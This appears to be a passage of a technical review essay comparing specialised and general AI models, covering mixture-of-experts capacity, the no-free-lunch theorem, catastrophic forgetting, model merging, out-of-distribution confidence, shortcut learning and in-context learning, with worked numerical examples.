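Parameter count also doesn't guarantee that a model uses its capacity well. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested a different kind of memory, the number of name-and-task pairs a model can recall from its prompt. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of size. But on a coarser measure that included larger models, the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24.

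### Adding capacity with experts

Extra capacity normally increases the computation needed to run a model, because every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this increase. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, used a model with 256 experts per layer. The layer receives a token as a list of numbers, $h$. The router scores all the experts, keeps the set $S$ of the eight with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one. The output is

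$$\gamma\,\text{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(h)+\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j\,\text{FFN}_j(h),$$

where each FFN is an expert. The shared expert processes every token, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it contributes. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3.1 billion for any one token.

Results from language models in earlier studies show that a mixture-of-experts model's idle parameters are still useful, because the model can store a fact in an expert it rarely uses. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, the total number of parameters explained 79% of the variation in factual scores, while the number of active parameters explained only 51%.

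Cui and colleagues tested whether extra capacity also reduces the accuracy a model loses by learning many tasks. Their models turn images, text, video and documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a search system can compare to find related items. The researchers trained specialists on either image classification or image retrieval, and generalists on the full mixture of tasks. The table gives the scores.

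| Model | Classification: specialist | Classification: generalist | Retrieval: specialist | Retrieval: generalist | Specialist's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 60.69 | 56.53 | 73.06 | 71.17 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 63.50 | 61.34 | 77.49 | 75.81 | 1.9 |
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion (3.1 billion active) | 59.73 | 58.97 | 74.04 | 72.54 | 1.1 |

The specialist's lead shrank as total capacity grew. Nearly all of that change came from classification, where the lead fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. In retrieval it fell only from 1.9 to 1.5.

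The comparison between the 2-billion model and the mixture of experts is the most informative because they use similar amounts of computing per token. The additional experts raised the generalist's score from 63.85 to 65.75, but the average score of the specialists, which each learned one group of tasks, barely changed, from 66.88 to 66.89. This is what we would expect if the small generalist lacked the capacity to learn all its tasks well.

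Cui and colleagues also looked for conflicting gradients. They rated each pair of ten task categories on a scale from 0, for no conflict, to 1, for gradients in exactly opposite directions. The average was 0.020 and the highest was 0.112. When they trained the router to send conflicting tasks to different experts, the overall score rose only from 69.5 to 69.8. They conclude that the generalists lost accuracy mainly because of limited capacity.

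That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The main conflict measurement used gradients with respect to the embeddings, so it could miss conflicts in the parameters that produce them. The three models also differ in more than capacity, and each was trained only once, so chance could explain part of the lead of about one point. Cui and colleagues also removed half of the experts from their main model and lost only 0.8 points. A model that was very short of capacity should have lost more, although they chose the least useful experts to remove.

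Extra parameters also have to be trained well. When Cui and colleagues made a mixture of experts by copying layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, using four experts gave no improvement for the same amount of computation, and using 32 made the model worse. They suspect their training data was too limited to teach a new router.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* interprets expert routing as an acknowledgment that sharing parameters uniformly has limits. That is partly fair, but the experts in Cui and colleagues' model divided the work more by type of input than by task. Two tasks with the same type of input used nearly the same experts, while photographs and document pages used quite different ones. The model is still a generalist whose tasks share most of their parameters.

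### What "no free lunch" says

The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, seems to show that no general learning method can be good at everything. It states that every learning method has the same average accuracy on cases outside its training data when all possible problems are weighted equally.

Suppose, for example, that each input consists of three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. A model is trained on five of the labelled inputs and must predict the labels of the other three. Those three can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever the model predicts, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under three and none right under one. Averaged over the eight labellings, its accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

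This follows from the assumption that all labellings are equally likely, which makes the labels independent coin tosses. The five known labels therefore contain no information about the other three, so neither a specialist nor a generalist can learn to predict them.

Real tasks have far more pattern than problems drawn at random from all possible ones. For example, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 years "leap" or "not leap". Fewer than $2^{900}$ computer programs are shorter than 900 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in $10^{30}$ of the labellings. Almost all the others have hardly any pattern. The leap-year rule fits in one line, and anyone who learns it can apply it to any year.

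The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learning method needs some assumption about which problems are likely. A method that relies on similar inputs having similar answers will do well on problems where that holds and badly on the rest, most of which nobody would ever want to solve. The theorem doesn't imply that one model can't learn both translation and arithmetic. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* uses the name for a different result, since the losses it describes depend on which strategies solve which problems, not on an average over every possible problem.

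### Can a generalist match every specialist?

However, a theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) states that a generalist matches or outperforms specialists on each task in a combined set if it has no excess loss on that set, meaning no loss above the irreducible minimum.

In this framework, excess loss arises when a model treats two situations that call for different next words as the same. For example, "Gift" means "poison" in German. Suppose 90% of the training text is English and 10% is German, and a model has to explain the word without being able to tell which language it is reading. Its best option is to give "present" a probability of 90% and "poison" 10%. Its loss is then 0.11 on the English cases and 2.30 on the German ones, an average of 0.33. A model that distinguishes the two languages can reduce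 both losses to zero.

The generalist result follows from a simple property of averages. If task $i$ makes up a share $a_i$ of the data and the model's excess loss on it is $\Delta_i$, then

$$\text{average excess loss}=\sum_i a_i\Delta_i.$$

No $\Delta_i$ can be negative, so if the average is zero, the excess loss must be zero on every task that occurs in the data, and a specialist can't do better than the irreducible minimum.

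The result is correct, but it requires the excess to be exactly zero, which no real training run achieves. If the average excess is a small number $\varepsilon$, the formula guarantees only that the excess on task $i$ is at most $\varepsilon/a_i$. For a task that makes up 0.1% of the data, an average excess of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 10 on that task. In the one-parameter example, the average loss of 0.36 allows a loss of up to 3.6 on task B, and the actual loss is 3.24. A generalist can therefore have a very small average excess and still do far worse than a specialist on a rare task.

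Dalla Riva also shows when the premise must fail. If every model of a given type merges some pair of situations that the training data distinguishes, none of them can reach zero excess loss. A larger model can remove this capacity limit, but broader training data can bring it back by adding distinctions to learn.

Even a model with enough capacity may drop a distinction that is seldom useful. Dalla Riva analyses a training goal with a penalty, $\beta$, on the amount of information the model keeps. Suppose two situations always have different next words in a share $f$ of contexts and are identical in all others. Keeping them apart then improves the model's score on this goal only if $f$ is greater than $\beta$. With a penalty of 0.02, the model would merge two situations that differ in only 1% of contexts. The penalty is a mathematical stand-in for a preference for simplicity, and Dalla Riva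 doesn't claim that ordinary training follows it.

A model may keep every distinction and still fail to use them all. The excess loss in the theorem assumes that the model turns its internal distinctions into predictions as well as possible. A real model can fall short of that, much as Llama 3 8B listed the right letters and then wrote "infield". Writing out intermediate steps may reduce this gap, but it can't restore a distinction that the model never learned.

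One of Dalla Riva's experiments bears on how much data a minor task needs. Dalla Riva trained models on Lisp, a programming language in which brackets have to balance, and varied the share of the code that had its brackets. A test then measured how much better the models predicted correct code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference in loss was about zero when no training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did and 0.78 when all of it did. A tenth of the data produced almost 60% of the full effect, so performance on a task doesn't have to fall in proportion to its share of the training data. However, Dalla Riva's experiments used very small models and didn't compare a perfect generalist with specialists.

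## When does a specialised model beat a general one?

Every real generalist has some excess loss, so only tests can show whether a specialist does better on a given task. The result depends heavily on what the two models have in common.

### What a comparison holds equal

To test whether breadth itself lowers accuracy, researchers need two models of the same size, trained on the same examples of a task, with one also trained on other tasks. Cui and colleagues came close to this comparison with their embedding models, and the specialists scored 1 to 3 points higher.

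A company choosing a model cares about what it gets for its money. Suppose fine-tuning a small model costs $20,000 and each answer then costs $0.001, while a large general model needs no fine-tuning but costs $0.02 per answer. If both are equally accurate, the small model becomes cheaper overall after about 1.05 million answers. After fine-tuning, the company could also take a majority vote over 20 of the small model's answers for the price of one answer from the large model.

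Many evaluations compare a small specialised model with a much larger general one. The results are useful to someone choosing between those two models, but they don't show whether specialisation or breadth caused the result, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

### Where specialists do better

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from the AutoLab group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports that specialised models did much better than a general one at robot control. AutoLab trained policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on 100 simulated household tasks. One policy shared by all the tasks succeeded in 27.2% of 1,000 attempts. AutoLab then trained policies of the same design on subsets of the tasks and assigned one to each task, which raised the success rate to 40.6%.

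AutoLab says this gain also reflects how it selected the policies and their settings. It chose them for each task based on earlier tests, which can raise the score even if none of the policies is a specialist. Suppose four general policies each have a success rate of either 20% or 40% on any given task, at random. Each averages 30%, but choosing the best one for every task gives an average of about 39%, because at least one of the four has the higher rate on 15 out of 16 tasks.

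The specialists also have more parameters in total. On 50 of the tasks, where success rose from 25.6% to 37.4%, AutoLab used 25 separately saved models. AutoLab suggests a single model with shared layers and small specialised parts, but hasn't tested one with parameters and compute matched. An entry using the same type of action model succeeded only 30.95% of the time on the organisers' hidden test cases, so some of the public score may depend on the particular test cases, although AutoLab may have configured that entry differently.

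AlphaFold is the usual example of a successful specialised model. DeepMind designed its architecture and training around one problem, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and in 2021 the model set a new standard of accuracy. This shows how well a specialised design can work. But AlphaFold competed with other structure-prediction methods, not with general models that had similar resources, so its success doesn't show that learning other tasks would have made it less accurate.

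*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a broad model with a trillion parameters and extra training on more than 100 scientific tasks. The model scored 52.5 on a benchmark about DNA, RNA and proteins, compared with 10.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 12.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two general models did better at programming, scoring 87.7 and 86.9 to Intern-S1-Pro's 74.3, and slightly better on a mathematics competition.

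The biology result probably overstates the difference in ability, because Intern-S1-Pro was trained on data made for that benchmark and the laboratory ran the benchmark with reasoning switched off. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

A small specialist can beat a general model several times its size. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on data about the biology of ageing. The questions, based on health-survey data, asked for a participant's age band, which of two participants was older, or whether someone would survive ten years. The tuned model answered 63.1% correctly. Qwen3-14B, about eight times as large, answered 20.3% correctly with reasoning switched off, and about 54% after an automated search for better prompts.

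A fixed answer that ignores the participant scores 53.9% on these questions. The tuned model beat that rule by 9 points, while the larger model did no better than it. Some of Qwen3-14B's errors were formatting failures. The scoring program could read only 56% of its answers when it answered without reasoning, and 34% when it had 1,536 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. Xu and Chen add that the tuned model's gain may come from practice on the same question formats with data from other years of the survey, rather than from wider knowledge of ageing.

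### Where broader models do better

Shanghai AI Laboratory also compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 over 21 tasks, compared with 39.2 for the biology model. It scored 78.1 to the biology model's 2.6 at predicting protein fluorescence, and 72.7 to 19.8 at identifying enzyme functions.

The laboratory attributes this to Intern-S1-Pro's greater size and general reasoning ability. But it also rewrote the training data into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro, keeping the biological content the same, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of size and breadth.

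The fluorescence and enzyme tasks account for nearly half of the total difference. Without them, Intern-S1-Pro averages 50.0 and the biology model 42.2. The biology model's score of 2.6 on fluorescence suggests that it had hardly learned the task, so that result is weak evidence of what a good specialist could do. The biology model still led on four of the 21 tasks, including classifying RNA that doesn't code for proteins, where it scored 63.1 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.5.

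Intern-S1-Pro's developers also tried to limit interference by putting one set of instructions before scientific training examples and a different set before general ones. These instructions resemble the signal that let the two-parameter model described earlier solve both of its tasks.

Broad training also seems to have helped AutoLab's more specialised robots. A policy trained on 12 tasks reached 13.3% success when it started from a general vision-language model, and 39.7% when it started from components already trained on all 100 tasks. The second policy had more training overall, so breadth may not explain the whole gain, but specialised models may well benefit from broad training first.

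A general model can also overtake specialists without training on their tasks. AutoLab cites the RoboDojo evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public robot policies across 42 tasks, but it had trouble with precise and fast movements. In finance, GPT-4 overtook specialised models in 2023.

### How fine-tuning erodes other abilities

If the fine-tuning examples don't involve an old ability, the loss doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at it, so the model may lose it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

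Forgetting can happen even when a model has enough capacity for both tasks. Take a model that outputs $u$ on task A and $u+v$ on task B, where the right outputs are 1 and −1. Training on A alone has left it with $u=1$ and $v=0$. Changing only $v$, to −2, would solve both tasks. But fine-tuning on B alone minimises

$$(u+v+1)^2,$$

which has the same slope for $u$ as for $v$. Gradient descent therefore lowers both equally and stops at $u=0$ and $v=-1$. The model now solves B, but its squared error on A has risen from 0 to 1.

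Mixing examples of A into the fine-tuning data would prevent this, because the loss would then be lowest at $u=1$ and $v=-2$. Freezing $u$ and training only $v$ would also work.

Xu and Chen measured a severe case by comparing the longevity model with the original Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on the longevity questions rose from 21.7% to 63.1%. Accuracy fell from 38.4% to 22.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and from 70.0% to 6.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

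Unreadable answers probably don't explain the collapse in mathematics, since the scoring program could read 99.2% of the tuned model's GSM8K answers in a run that allowed only short reasoning. The two versions also handle the output layer differently, so Xu and Chen attribute the figures to the entire fine-tuning procedure.

A model can improve at one kind of task without losses like these. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with a model trained to work with long documents. On questions that draw on several documents, the long-document model scored 43.1 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 23.4. The long-document model also averaged 73.3 against 72.5 on mathematics in six languages, and 59.6 against 59.3 on general knowledge in 16 languages. Its training uses the model's own outputs, and this may change its existing behaviour less than training on text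 written by others.

Developers can also leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small additional network, called an adapter. AutoLab froze the main policy of a coffee-making robot and trained an adapter with about 860,000 parameters, which helped the robot recover after failing to grasp a paper filter. At one step, the robot recovered in 94 of 100 trials with the adapter and 14 without it. At another, it recovered in 82 with the adapter and 8 without it. Switching the adapter off restores the original policy exactly, so training it can't cause permanent forgetting. While switched on, the adapter may still make the robot worse at other tasks.

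### Merging a specialist with a general model

Another remedy is to average the parameters of a specialist and a more general model. If $\theta_0$ is the list of the general model's parameters and $\theta_1$ the specialist's, the merged model is

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In the example with $u$ and $v$, setting $\alpha$ to one half gives $u=0.5$ and $v=-0.5$. The squared error on B falls from 4 to 1, which is three quarters of the specialist's gain, while the error on A rises only to 0.25, a quarter of the specialist's loss. Merging can therefore be a good compromise when the errors change as smoothly as they do here.

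In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) tested model merging on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. They started from one released model and trained a plain version, then specialists with extra examples of particular skills. Among the specialists, one learned to cope with misleading option names, another to classify human-resources requests, a third to resist instructions hidden in a text, and a fourth to read long inputs.

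Models halfway between the plain version and each of these four specialists kept 77%, 83%, 33% and 75% of the specialist's gain. Three of these figures are close to the three quarters in the simple example, but the figure for resisting hidden instructions was only 33%.

Khan and colleagues also tried to combine all four skills in one model. The table shows what share of the specialists' gains each method kept on average, and how general accuracy changed compared with the plain version. TIES, a published merging method, keeps only the largest parameter changes and discards those that go against the predominant direction.

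| Method | Share of gains kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four specialists | 52% | +1.7 points |
| Add all four sets of changes in full | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 points |
| Train one model on all the examples (two versions) | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 points |

Joint training did best by a wide margin, and on average it gave larger gains than the specialists made on their own skills. The joint models were no larger than the specialists, so this counts against the idea that breadth always reduces accuracy. However, the joint models saw more data, and the skills overlapped enough for examples of one to help with another.

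The experiment is a weak test of whether merging can reverse forgetting. Most of each specialist's training examples were the same ones used for the plain version, so its training still covered general skills. The data were also synthetic and labelled by language models, and retraining one specialist with a different random seed changed the average share kept by up to 8 points. Merging remains useful when the original training data are unavailable or joint training would be too expensive.

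### The argument that AI should specialise

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argue that AI research should stop aiming for generality. They first claim that humans are not general. Evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we overlook other tasks because we can't do them. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player only by human standards, since ordinary computers can easily beat him.

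Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the limits, but that fraction may still include nearly everything people want done, so the limits don't imply that an AI system should cover fewer tasks.

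They next argue that an intelligence can be very useful without being general. This is hard to dispute, and AlphaFold is a good example. They also argue that researchers disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means, and that the existing definitions are unachievable, inconsistent or impossible to measure. If so, that is a reason to choose a better goal, but it doesn't show that specialised models are more accurate.

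The case for specialised models rests mainly on limited resources. A fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks would leave almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should do better. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems, but the theorem doesn't apply to a limited set of real tasks. Their other argument is interference, where learning one task worsens performance on another. This does occur, though more capacity can reduce it. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

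A generalist can beat a specialist because it only has to cover a finite number of tasks and can have a much larger training budget. Suppose 100 organisations can each pay for one unit of training. They can train 100 specialists with one unit each, or pool their money and train one generalist with 100 units. If only 5% of the generalist's training is useful for a particular task, it has had five times as much useful training as the specialist for that task. This depends on the tasks having enough in common and on the model being large enough to learn them all.

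After the broad training, each organisation could fine-tune its own copy of the generalist. This is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. They want a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and at other useful tasks, and they would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect to build it through self-supervised learning, in which a model acquires broad knowledge from unlabelled data. The disagreement is therefore about whether to use separate models after the broad training.

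Their claim on that point is difficult to test. They say a system that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist unless it specialises internally, for instance by routing different tasks to different parameters. If a generalist did match the specialist, they could say it must have specialised internally. A fair test would have to fix the total number of parameters and the training budget, and count a system with internal routing as one model.

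### When each kind of model is the better choice

A specialised model's advantage depends on how much of its work falls within its speciality. Based on Xu and Chen's figures, the tuned Qwen model is more accurate overall than the original on a mixture of longevity questions and school mathematics only if more than about 60% of the questions are about longevity.

Using both models can work better than using either alone. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the original model would get about 46% right and the tuned one about 35%. With a router that sends 90% of the questions to the right model, the two together would get about 61% right. Scientists already divide work in a similar way. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 million interactions with Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. It found that scientists used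 language models for general analysis, programming and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, data generation and classification within their fields.

Specialisation also helps with unusual kinds of data, at least in the part of a model that processes them. Turning a long series of sensor readings into text or a picture can lose numerical detail, so Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for such signals. It beat every general model in the comparison on nine scientific tasks, by 1.5 to 70 points. Those models were mostly small or from earlier generations, so newer ones might narrow the gap. Intern-S1-Pro is itself a broad model, so a general model with a specialised input component may be enough for such data.

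Plentiful data for a task also favours a specialised model, as in the earlier pooling example. But a large dataset can still contain few examples of a particular situation. AutoLab's robots had 200 demonstrations of each task. Only 30 of the demonstrations showed a robot putting a drill in a toolbox. These followed 16 pairs of earlier actions, with one to five examples of each pair.

Across 97 tasks, sequences with at most five examples made up 3.7% of all occurrences. Demonstrations averaged about ten sequences, so if the rare ones were spread at random, about a third of demonstrations would include at least one. A specialist trained only on its own task may therefore encounter rare sequences fairly often, and broader training may supply related examples.

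A general model has the advantage when tasks change often, because each change may require fine-tuning the specialist again. Khan and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model as small as Laya takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. Someone must then check that the new version can still do everything else, which may take much longer.

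## What does a model do with an input unlike its training data?

Fine-tuning a specialist after each change works only if somebody notices the change. Until then the model keeps answering, even though some of its inputs are now out-of-distribution, meaning they are of a kind that was rare or absent in training. The training loss doesn't directly limit its answers to those inputs. Suppose a model learns from three examples, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and matching outputs 1, 2 and 3. The formulas $y=x$ and $y=x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ both fit these examples perfectly, but they give 4 and 10 for an input of 4, and 10 and 514 for an input of 10. The model's design and training procedure determine which formula it ends up closer to.

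A model is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply after a change that should not make the problem harder. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes how researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and a vision system classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The system assigned the altered sign to a category it already had, one with nearly the opposite meaning for a driver.

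### Dividing probability among fixed classes

An image classifier trained on dogs, cats and horses computes a score $z$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 for "dog", "cat" and "horse" give probabilities of 79%, 18% and 4%. Apart from rounding, the three always add up to 100%, even for a photograph of a toaster, because the formula divides all the probability among these labels. The 79% means only that the picture fits "dog" better than it fits "cat" or "horse".

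If all three scores triple, to 6, 1.5 and −3, "dog" gets 99%. This can happen without the picture becoming any more like a dog. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by larger and larger factors, the units eventually stop switching between these two states. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the whole network is then a single formula, $Vx+a$, with fixed $V$ and $a$. Tripling the input from there roughly triples the scores, so the leading class pulls further ahead. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from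 anything in training.

Real inputs often have a limited range of values. A pixel can't be brighter than white, for example, so a picture can get only so far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a model's confidence on such inputs therefore can't get arbitrarily close to 100%, although it can still be high.

The 2023 paper's remedy is to add a class that receives nearly all the probability far from the training data. For example, suppose the three scores are 2, 0.5 and −1 times the distance of the input, and the score of a fourth class is 4 less than the square of the distance. At a distance of 1, where the training data lie, the fourth class gets about 0.5% of the probability. At a distance of 3 it gets 27%, and at 5 it gets more than 99.99%. However, a photograph of a toaster has the same range of pixel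 values as one of a dog, so it may not be far from the training data by this measure.

### Falling back on the average

Some networks instead become less confident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images or text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches after training on photographs of the same kinds of object. The less the test data resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to the best constant answer, which is the single output that minimises the training loss when it is given for every input. If 60% of the training pictures show dogs, 30% cats and 10% horses, the best constant answer gives every picture a 60% probability of showing a dog, 30% a cat and 10% a horse.

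Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the weights less well. Their signal shrank in the later layers until the biases determined most of the output. The output from the biases alone was close to the best constant answer, meaning the one that would give the lowest average error on the training data if the network gave it for every input.

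*Exactness at Inference* (2026) tries to reconcile this with runaway outputs by limiting them to networks that predict an unrestricted number and have no normalisation, a step that rescales the signal inside the network. It argues that probabilities can't run away because they stay between 0 and 1. This doesn't resolve the conflict for classifiers, whose probabilities can still rise to almost 1, as Hein and colleagues describe. A more likely explanation is that the two groups considered different inputs. Hein and colleagues' result concerns inputs that move ever further away in one direction, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly used recognisable pictures that had been rotated, blurred by noise or drawn in another style. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error, and they don't claim to know exactly when the drift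 occurs.

The drift is useful if the constant answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any fixed class would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5. A network that has fallen back on these averages therefore abstains. But a network that predicts drug doses would fall back on something near the average dose. *Exactness at Inference* considers this kind of answer more dangerous in some respects than an absurd one, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

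### Shortcuts

An input can look ordinary to a person and still be unlike the training data in the one respect the model relies on. The model may be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The networks could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, partly from details such as the markers that technicians place beside the patient. Knowing the hospital system makes the diagnosis much easier to guess, even without any information about the patient's lungs.

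Suppose each hospital supplies the same number of images and a model can identify only which hospital an image came from. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it would rank the sick patient higher about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. If both patients came from the same hospital, the figure would be 50%, no better than chance.

An ordinary test would not reveal this. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, which contains images from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. The shortcut works as well on those images as it did in training, so the model would score 79% again. More X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't help either. Developers need to test on images from elsewhere to find the problem. When Zech and colleagues did this, the networks did worse at the outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

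Gradient descent tends to find shortcuts because they are often easy to compute. Once a model uses a shortcut that is right in 95% of training cases, only the remaining 5% still produce much loss, so further training does little to teach it the real signs of disease. The shortcut was also useful in these two hospitals, where the source of the image was real evidence about the patient, just as the commonness of a mushroom is real evidence in a particular wood.

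### Working out which task a prompt asks for

A language model can write any answer, including "none of these", rather than choosing from a short list. But it must infer from the prompt what kind of task to perform, which is called task inference. Developers noticed with GPT-3 in 2020 that a few worked examples in the prompt are often enough for this, without any change to the model's parameters, which is called in-context learning.

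Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model weighs the tasks it knows from training. Each task gets a weight proportional to its prior multiplied by how well it fits the prompt,

$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{task})\times P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{task}),$$

and the answer is a mixture of what the tasks would produce, in proportion to these weights. The prior here belongs to whole tasks, not to particular words in the answer.

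A common task can then beat the one that the user describes. Suppose a prompt asks for a list of words in order of their second letters. Ordinary alphabetical sorting is 1,000 times as common in the training text. The wording of the prompt is 200 times as likely if the writer wants second-letter sorting, but it isn't conclusive, because explanations of ordinary sorting also mention second letters, which settle ties. The result is

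$$\frac{P(\text{alphabetical}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{second letter}\mid\text{prompt})}=1000\times\frac{1}{200}=5,$$

so the model gives the ordinary task a probability of 83%. It has not overlooked the instruction. It has given the instruction too little weight to overcome the prior.

The user then adds a worked example that is 20 times as likely under second-letter sorting as under the familiar task. The odds change from 5 to 1 against the requested task to 4 to 1 in its favour, and a second such example raises them to 80 to 1. As with the cipher, a model that processed the instruction more precisely would also depend less on the prior. A prior that favours a familiar task over the one described may also explain some errors on altered versions of well-known puzzles.

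Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text generated from a set of hidden rules. Small models trained on this text could pick up one of those rules from examples in a prompt, but they failed when the examples followed a rule outside the set. The formula predicts this failure, because a task with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero however many examples support it.

### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

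A language model that only selected among tasks it already knew could never learn a new one from a prompt. Some experiments fit this description quite well. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models examples of classification tasks with random labels in place of the right ones, and accuracy barely fell. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognise the kind of task, the kind of text and the answer format, and to have relied on their training for the rest.

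The difference between recognising and learning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model has trained on three tasks, multiplying by 1, 2 or 3, where random noise with a variance of 0.25 affects every answer. A prompt then gives examples of multiplying by 2.4. For an input of 1, the outputs scatter around 2.4, which is 0.4 away from the answer under "multiply by 2" and 0.6 away from the answer under "multiply by 3". Each such example favours 2 over 3 by a factor of about

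$$e^{(0.6^2-0.4^2)/(2\times 0.25)}\approx 1.5.$$

After ten examples, the model's odds in favour of 2 are about 55 to 1. More examples only raise those odds, even though 2 is wrong. A model that could learn the new task would average the outputs and get close to 2.4.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on a larger version of this problem, with eight hidden numbers per task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they varied the number of different tasks in the training data. Models trained on few tasks behaved like the recogniser and did badly on new tasks. Beyond a threshold of very roughly 16,000 training tasks, models solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the numbers from the examples alone.

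The recogniser is still the best possible predictor for the training tasks, even when there are many of them. So the models that learned new tasks were less than optimal on their training distribution, and did better outside it because of this. This weakens any argument that a model trained to match its data must always treat new problems as old ones. The result doesn't establish where the threshold lies for a commercial language model, whose training text isn't divided into countable tasks.

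There is also evidence that large models learn from examples in the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the labels swapped, so that favourable film reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning, while large ones often followed the swapped labels, which they could only have taken from the prompt. This is compatible with the result of Min and colleagues, because the random labels in their experiment contained no consistent rule to learn.

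In 2024 Google reported a more impressive case involving Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. When researchers put a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such tests comes from the translated sentences, and little from the grammar's explanations. The models still learned something new, but mainly by imitating examples.

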